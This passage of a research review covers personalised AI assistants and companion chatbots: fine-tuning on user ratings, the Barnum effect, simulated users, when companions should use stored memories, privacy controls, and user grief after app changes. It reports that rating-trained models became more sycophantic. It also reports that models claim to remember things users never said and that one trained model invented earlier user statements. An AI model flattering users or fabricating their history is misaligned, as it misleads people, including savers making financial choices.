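The researchers made the remaining two versions by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further. They trained one on everyone's pooled ratings. The other used the same ratings but also learned a short numerical code for each person. The software placed this code before the conversation, where a written profile would normally go.

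| Version | Chosen for the best first reply | Rating compared with the ordinary model, out of 100 | Average first reply, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – | 306 |
| User information in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 | 262 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 | about 355 |
| Trained with individual codes | 31.8% | +5.8 | about 355 |

Guessing from demographics worked worst. Conversations with that version averaged 52 points, compared with 59 for the version with a fuller summary and 65 for the version with individual codes. The ordinary model's average works out at about 59, so the fuller summary did no better than having no information about the user.

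The prompted versions did poorly in large part because their replies were shorter. Every extra 100 characters in a first reply multiplied the odds that people would choose it by about 1.57. When the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted versions were no longer significantly less likely to be people's favourite. It is therefore safer to conclude that user information in the prompt didn't help than that it did harm. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and current assistants may make better use of a profile.

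Training on everyone's ratings produced most of the benefit, and the individual codes added only about 1.5 points. The system has no code for new users, but it can use a general one that reflects common preferences, so they could get most of the benefit in their first conversation.

However, the training made both fine-tuned versions not only more specific but also more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. People gave higher ratings to replies with any of these traits, so an assistant trained on such ratings might learn to praise a saver for putting all their money into one company. Specificity had the strongest association with ratings. An extra point for it on a ten-point scale was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy.

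People also cared how an assistant learned about them. They gave methods that rely on their stated preferences or ratings an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer things from demographics, chat history or psychological traits. A saver might therefore prefer being asked directly about risk to having an assistant work out their attitude from old chats.

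### Can simulated users replace real ones?

The results for CAPE and *PrefDisco* come entirely from simulated users, so it matters how closely those users resemble real people. Kirk and colleagues repeated the *PRISM-X* experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant based on that person's profile. When the simulated users held their own conversations, they ranked the four versions in the same overall order as the humans.

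The simulations were much worse at predicting individuals. They matched the real participant's favourite version 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Including the participant's actual conversations raised this to 40%. By comparison, participants ranked their own highest-rated version first 69% of the time. Simulations can probably show which way of asking works better on average, but not whether it would satisfy a particular saver.

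Simulated users can also accept false claims that a real person would be more likely to object to. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, the model trained by trial and error began making up things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them.

### Replies that only sound personal

An assistant that knows nothing about a user can still seem to know them. "You're careful with money, but you don't want to miss out" describes almost anyone who asks about savings. People readily accept such general descriptions as being about them in particular, which psychologists call the Barnum effect.

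In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Bertram Forer (1949) showed that people can find a generic description accurate when they think it was written for them. Forer gave 39 psychology students a personality test and, a week later, gave them all the same text, which they thought was their individual results. The text came largely from an astrology book and included the line "Security is one of your major goals in life." According to a review by Dickson and Kelly (1985), *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, the students rated the text's accuracy 4.3 out of 5 on average, and only five rated it below 4.

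Many students still find fake tests convincing. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a fake online test. Of these, 85% rated its effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

*The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee, 2024), a master's thesis at MIT, reports a similar experiment on investing. The 238 participants invested an imaginary $10,000 over ten rounds of a game. They then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI analysis, astrology or their personality. Lee had written all the predictions in advance and assigned them at random. Half the participants read that they would be rational investors with higher returns, and the other half that they would be impulsive investors with lower returns.

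| Average rating out of 7 | Flattering predictions | Unflattering predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 5.18 | 3.70 |
| Valid | 4.89 | 3.70 |
| Useful | 4.34 | 3.61 |
| Reliable | 4.07 | 3.32 |

People found the flattering predictions quite personal, even though the predictions had nothing to do with how they had played. They didn't believe everything, since the unflattering predictions scored below the midpoint. Some may have had good reason to reject those, for example if they had just invested cautiously for ten rounds. Lee didn't include genuine predictions, so the experiment can't show whether real tailoring would have felt more personal than the sham.

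Posts by satisfied users are even weaker evidence. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined Chinese social media posts by people who had asked chatbots to tell their fortunes. Many of those who gave an opinion called DeepSeek highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The study attributes this partly to the Barnum effect and partly to people being more likely to post about an amazing prediction than a dull or wrong one.

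Sham tailoring seems less effective when people can easily judge the result. Lee describes an earlier experiment in which people rated personalised film recommendations no higher than non-personalised ones. A film is easier to assess than a claim about one's hidden character. Savings advice is more like the personality sketch, because a beginner can't easily tell whether a fund suits them.

*PRISM-X* shows that a reply can feel personal without any deception. When people compared opening replies and picked the one that seemed most tailored to them, the model trained on everyone's ratings beat the one with their own details in its prompt, even though the winning model had no information about them. In 79% of cases, the reply they thought most personal was also their favourite, so they may partly be using "personal" to mean "good".

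However, personalising an assistant's style doesn't always improve people's opinion of it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) tested two kinds of personalisation in AI-assisted decisions. Personalising only the style had no detectable effect on any of eight ratings of the AI, including trust in its performance and its morals. Using people's context changed their decisions and made them feel more influenced, but it didn't detectably raise their trust either.

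### When the thinness shows

A user may discover how little the assistant knows by asking why a fund is right for them in particular, or by finding that a friend in very different circumstances got the same plan. None of these experiments measured how such a discovery affects trust. Forer's students rated their results before he told them that the results were identical, so the ratings don't measure how they felt about the test afterwards.

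A related experiment suggests that empty promises about a system influence people less once they have used it. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), people did a pointing task with what they believed was help from AI. They expected to do better than without it, but their ratings afterwards were no higher. This may not apply to savers, who rarely get feedback as quickly as people who have just done a task themselves.

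The assistant could admit what it doesn't know and still give advice: "I don't know when you'll need this money. If it's within a few years, keep it in savings accounts. If not, consider a share fund." The user gets a useful answer at once and can choose the option that fits. To do this reliably, the assistant has to recognise when it lacks relevant information. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) describes an assistant that works out which preferences matter for a request, looks for them in the user's profile, and asks if it finds none.

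It is less clear whether admitting ignorance raises trust. The nearest evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which tested ways of showing how certain a chatbot was of its facts. Before learning whether an answer was correct, people trusted it most with a confidence label and least with a confidence percentage, but the difference was small (d = 0.13). They also rated correct answers as only slightly more accurate than wrong ones (d = 0.16).

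These results may not apply when the assistant knows little about the user. An assistant that is unsure of current interest rates may seem incompetent, but a new user has no reason to expect it to know about a house deposit they haven't mentioned.

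## When a companion should use what it remembers

A companion app can remember its user accurately and still annoy them. Someone who confides on Monday that they are lonely may welcome a gentle question about it the next evening, but hate the same question in the middle of a joke. Some of the unease about personalised chatbots could therefore come from badly timed or irrelevant remarks rather than from being known. Companies could address that unease by using what they store more carefully, but if people dislike being known, companies should store less.

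The five-day DeepMind trial fits the second explanation, since Akbulut and colleagues found no sign that discreet tailoring made replies seem less appropriate. But no group talked to a chatbot that used the same details clumsily, so the trial can't show that tact made the difference.

### What companion users complained about

*Before Bringing It Up*, by Zihan Guo, Roxy He and Junwei Quan, draws on interviews with 14 people who used AI companions or role-play characters. Six interviews were exploratory. The other eight covered specific occasions when a companion had remembered, forgotten or brought something up, and yielded eight themes.

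The first theme is that remembering can show care, and that failing to use information can disappoint users as much as overusing it. One participant had to repeat image instructions that were already in the conversation with a chatbot. The second is that people prefer a companion to carry on naturally rather than announce that it remembers. One liked the question "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?" Another liked a role-play character who silently repeated a familiar gesture, putting the user's hand in his pocket.

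The third theme is timing. One participant was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?", because they had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another wanted an iced drink, and the companion reminded them to avoid cold things. The fourth theme is bringing up subjects the user had closed. One person started a new conversation to keep a personal problem out of it, but the companion raised it anyway. This suggests that people treat conversations as separate settings, as contextual integrity would require.

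The fifth theme is control. One participant wanted the companion to ask before using a memory, while others wanted to inspect, correct or delete what it had stored. The sixth is that memories go out of date. One companion was still mentioning a cold weeks later. The seventh is that a few remarks shouldn't become a fixed label. One participant was sometimes outgoing, but the companion treated them as introverted in every situation.

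The last theme covers accuracy, attribution and proportion. One companion put a user's academic details into a document about somebody else. Another mentioned a character's green agate watch so often that a nice detail became tiresome.

Nearly all these complaints are about how a companion used a memory, and none of the eight themes is that companions should remember nothing. But the interviewees had chosen to use companions, some for years. The interviews therefore support the clumsiness explanation for companion users, though they provide little evidence about people who want a chatbot only for information.

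### Five checks and four outcomes

The researchers turned the themes into Reconsider, a set of instructions that the model receives with the user's history and latest message. The model must put each relevant item through five checks. A good result on one check can't make up for failing another, so the model should not use a memory that the user has put off limits, however useful it would be.

Suppose a companion has stored the note "Leila stopped drinking alcohol in June". In November, Leila writes that she has been promoted and wants help planning a celebration for that evening.

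| Check | What the model should ask | Leila's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whose information is this, and does it still hold? | It is about Leila, and she has said nothing since to change it |
| Permission | Does the user allow this use now? | She has set no limits on the subject |
| Added value | Would the reply be worse without it? | Yes, because the companion might suggest a cocktail bar |
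| Present justification | Why use it now? | It rules out some of the possible plans |
| Scope | How much does it really support? | Avoiding plans built around alcohol, but not assuming that she is struggling or dislikes parties |

The model then chooses one of four outcomes. Here, it should use the memory silently, perhaps by suggesting dinner and a late film without explaining why. If Leila had asked for help with a spreadsheet, it should ignore the memory. If she had asked what she had managed to change this year, it should mention the drinking directly.

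The fourth outcome is that the companion asks first. If Leila had told it to check before using anything about her health, it could say, "Shall I take anything from our earlier chats into account?" The question shouldn't reveal the subject, because she may not want to be reminded of it.

The case would be harder if Leila had said, "Don't bring up my drinking again." Guo and colleagues argue that a companion shouldn't treat a ban on mentioning something as permission to use it covertly. Under a strict reading of that rule, the companion couldn't use the memory at all and might suggest the cocktail bar after all. Leila probably wanted it to stop talking about her drinking but still avoid suggesting bars. The companion can't be sure which she meant, and asking would bring up the subject.

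### Testing the procedure

The researchers wrote 80 scenarios based on the eight memory interviews and had five models answer each twice, once with Reconsider and once with a few brief rules, such as not inventing history. Two AI judges, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1, then compared the 400 pairs of replies without being told which replies used Reconsider.

GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider reply in 36.5% of pairs and the other reply in 21.3%, a margin of about 15 percentage points, and made no choice in the rest. Fable 5.1 chose the Reconsider reply in 50.8% of pairs and the other in 28.0%, a margin of about 23 points.

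| Model that wrote the replies | Net margin, GPT-6 Pro judging | Net margin, Fable 5.1 judging |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +41.2 | +35.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +21.2 | +38.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | +17.5 | +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | −6.2 | +17.5 |

With both judges, the gains for DeepSeek and Gemini were too large to attribute to chance. Grok's gain was clear only when GPT-6 Pro was the judge, and Claude and GPT showed no clear gain.

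In one scenario, a user who had been anxious about an exam for two weeks thought it had gone well and wanted to celebrate. With the brief rules, DeepSeek mentioned the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing" when it suggested putting them aside. With Reconsider, it referred only to recent tension and suggested a meal, a film or a walk.

Caution could also make replies worse. Another user said they were sleeping badly because of "that thing", and the history contained two possibilities, a delayed project and a lease renewal. With the brief rules, Grok named both and asked which one the user meant. With Reconsider, it said it couldn't tell what the user meant and left them to explain. Both judges preferred the first reply.

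There are two reasons to doubt that the memory rules caused much of the improvement. When both judges picked a winner, they picked the same one only 68% of the time, and no human users rated the replies. In a smaller comparison, the researchers deleted the memory rules from Reconsider but kept its general advice about conversation. For DeepSeek, the full version beat the version without memory rules by only 10.0 and 8.8 points, far less than its lead over the brief rules. Most of DeepSeek's improvement may therefore have come from the general advice.

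### Three kinds of over-personalisation

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem on a larger scale, with 1,700 test questions built around the long conversations of 20 people. It divides over-personalisation into three kinds.

Irrelevance means bringing in personal information when the question doesn't call for it. A keen cook who asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, two ways of sending web pages, doesn't need kitchen comparisons. Some of the questions make this mistake more tempting, such as when a software engineer asks how to entertain a six-year-old nephew. Sycophancy includes agreeing with a user's false beliefs, taking their side in moral disputes, and claiming to remember things they never said. For example, a user who never mentioned studying in Germany might ask whether the chatbot remembers hearing about it. Repetition means giving nearly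 the same answer to different questions.

An AI judge scored the first two kinds. For repetition, the researchers converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated

repetition score = 1 − average similarity between pairs of replies,

so a higher score means more variety. They tested six models, each without memory and with five memory systems. Adding memory lowered a model's overall score by between 26.2% and 61.1%. The table shows some results for GPT-4o mini, an older model, where 100 is the best possible score. Simple retrieval looks up relevant passages from past conversations, while MemU organises what it has learned about the user into a more elaborate store.

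| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated question | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Tempting but unrelated question | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Repetition | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Nonexistent memory | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

Part of the problem was that the memory systems nearly always returned memories, even when nothing stored was relevant. The models then gave these memories more than twice as much weight as the user's question, after adjusting for length.

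These figures don't show how often over-personalisation happens in ordinary use. Human reviewers kept a question only if they found the reply with memory inappropriate compared with the reply without it, so the test consists of cases where memory had already made the reply worse. The repetition score can also penalise reasonable replies. Someone who asks how to stay productive at home, and then how to focus at home, should probably get similar advice.

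Hu and colleagues also proposed a filter called Self-ReCheck, which keeps only the retrieved memories that a language model judges helpful for answering the question. Filtering by similarity of topic wouldn't work as well, because the questions likely to trigger over-personalisation resemble the stored memories. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the filter raised scores on the over-personalisation test by 29% on average. It also slightly improved the model's ability to use memories when it should, perhaps because there were fewer unhelpful ones.

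One advantage over Reconsider is that a memory the filter removes can't appear in the reply. Reconsider gives the model every memory and relies on it to leave out what doesn't belong. But the filter selects memories only for usefulness, so it would probably keep the note about Leila's drinking, and it can't determine whether the companion should explain why it isn't suggesting a bar.

### Permission to store, to use and to mention

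A user could reasonably let a companion store a fact and use it to plan an evening, but not want the companion to mention it. Storing, using and mentioning a fact are separate permissions, and most controls don't distinguish between them. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of control. One deletes stored information, and another turns the chatbot's recall of past conversations on or off. None of the nine lets a user allow the chatbot to use a memory without mentioning it.

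The researchers then surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least monthly. Participants imagined a new chatbot with one of the controls, then rated how much the control would change their willingness to use the chatbot, how protected they would feel, and how helpful they would expect it to be. Each person did this for four controls.

The table compares some of the controls against a button for deleting individual conversations. A figure of 0.40 means the odds of a higher rating were 60% lower than for the deletion button.

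| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the account and all data | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Anonymous chat | No clear difference | 0.62 | No clear difference |
| Memory switch | 0.40 | 0.32 | No clear difference |
| Opting out of model training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

These figures show only that people valued the memory switch less than the deletion button. They may still have preferred that to having no control, though Kwesi and colleagues sometimes write as if the switch puts people off.

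Participants' comments explain why the switch did better on helpfulness than on protection. About a third (114) valued continuity, and one said memory made them feel "like I'm being heard". Another thought memory would help the chatbot spot patterns, but worried that the more it knew, "the more it can hold against you". The ChatGPT users interviewed for *AI Never Forgets* also had mixed feelings.

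Deletion appealed partly because participants thought it would let them be more honest. Of the participants, 116 said privacy controls, especially deletion, would help them open up, 121 doubted the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. The study was hypothetical, so it shows what people expect from these controls, not whether they confide more when they have them.

Some participants also liked deletion or anonymous chats because they didn't want to be reminded of their worst moments. One dreaded a "cringe archive". The karaoke singer had a similar complaint, but deleting the chat might not have helped. ChatGPT and Claude can keep a memory after the chat it came from is gone, so someone could delete a chat about a bad evening and still get asked about it.

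### Companions that forget

A companion that avoids these mistakes by saying little about the past will disappoint people in another way. For the master's thesis *Memory Limitations and Relationship Maintenance in Human-AI Chatbot Interactions* (Leiden University, 2026), Danisan interviewed 12 frequent users of ChatGPT and Character.AI about chatbots that forget. Eleven described at least one occasion when a chatbot forgot something, but the study sought people who had experienced this, so the figure doesn't show that forgetting is common.

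Most users were annoyed when the chatbot forgot things, and six reacted more strongly when it forgot something personal. One compared it to a sister forgetting their birthday. Another, who thought of the chatbot as "just a robot", felt disappointed for "maybe a millisecond". Three said they became less open afterwards, while two stayed as open or became more so. Many tried to restore the connection by reminding the chatbot, pinning messages or pasting in summaries of old chats.

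Users may think a chatbot has no memory if they see no sign of it. In the MEM-STRESS study by Shimgekar and colleagues, one person without a smart ring wished the chatbot "had longitudinal memory" and would look for patterns in their stress, although it already had a summary of their past conversations. Using memories silently, as Reconsider often recommends, risks this complaint.

Losing continuity may hurt users more than having it helps them. That could reconcile these reactions with the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which memory had no effect on most measures of attachment. People in that trial whose chatbot had no memory had never had one to lose, whereas Danisan's participants expected the chatbot to remember, often after telling it a great deal.

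### Companions that change

Companies sometimes break continuity for all their users at once. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) analysed complaints from a Reddit community for users of Replika, a companion app. When an update in December 2020 wiped the companions' history with their users, people grieved.

A companion's manner, as well as its memory, can make it feel like the same companion. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role-play for everyone. Companions that had flirted back now said "let's change the subject". De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found signs of mourning and worse mental health in users' posts after the change. They explain this as a loss of identity, in which users felt their original companion had gone. They cite earlier research in which people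 judged whether someone was still the same person more by their morals and personality than by their memories. If that applies to companions, a perfect memory won't protect a relationship from an update that changes the companion's manner.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that users who blamed the company for changes to their companion tended to think it was still there but restricted, while those who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to treat it as lost. This may be why it can help to let users restore their old companion, as Replika did in March 2023 for people who had joined before February.

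*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 changes that companies had made to companions or chatbots, and analysed 19 of them using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments. It compared the 90 days before each change with the two weeks after it, and used unrelated communities to allow for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, and the language of grief became more intense. Several of these increases were larger when the company had removed something that supported the relationship, such as access to a particular model.

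The posts show what communities wrote, and users in general may have felt differently. The software that classified the posts could also mistake talk of a companion's "death" for something more serious. Still, companies could do more to soften these changes, since Do and colleagues judged that only 10 of the 30 changes came with adequate notice and only eight with practical help, such as a way to export old conversations.

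A single rule for forgetting would not suit everyone. One of the 30 changes was an experiment by the companion app Chai, which showed users only the last 14 days of their chats. People objected because they liked to return to old conversations and continue them. Yet one participant in *Before Bringing It Up* thought a week was long enough for a companion to remember a passing mood. A companion could let moods expire and keep shared stories, as long as users can see how each memory is classified and correct it.
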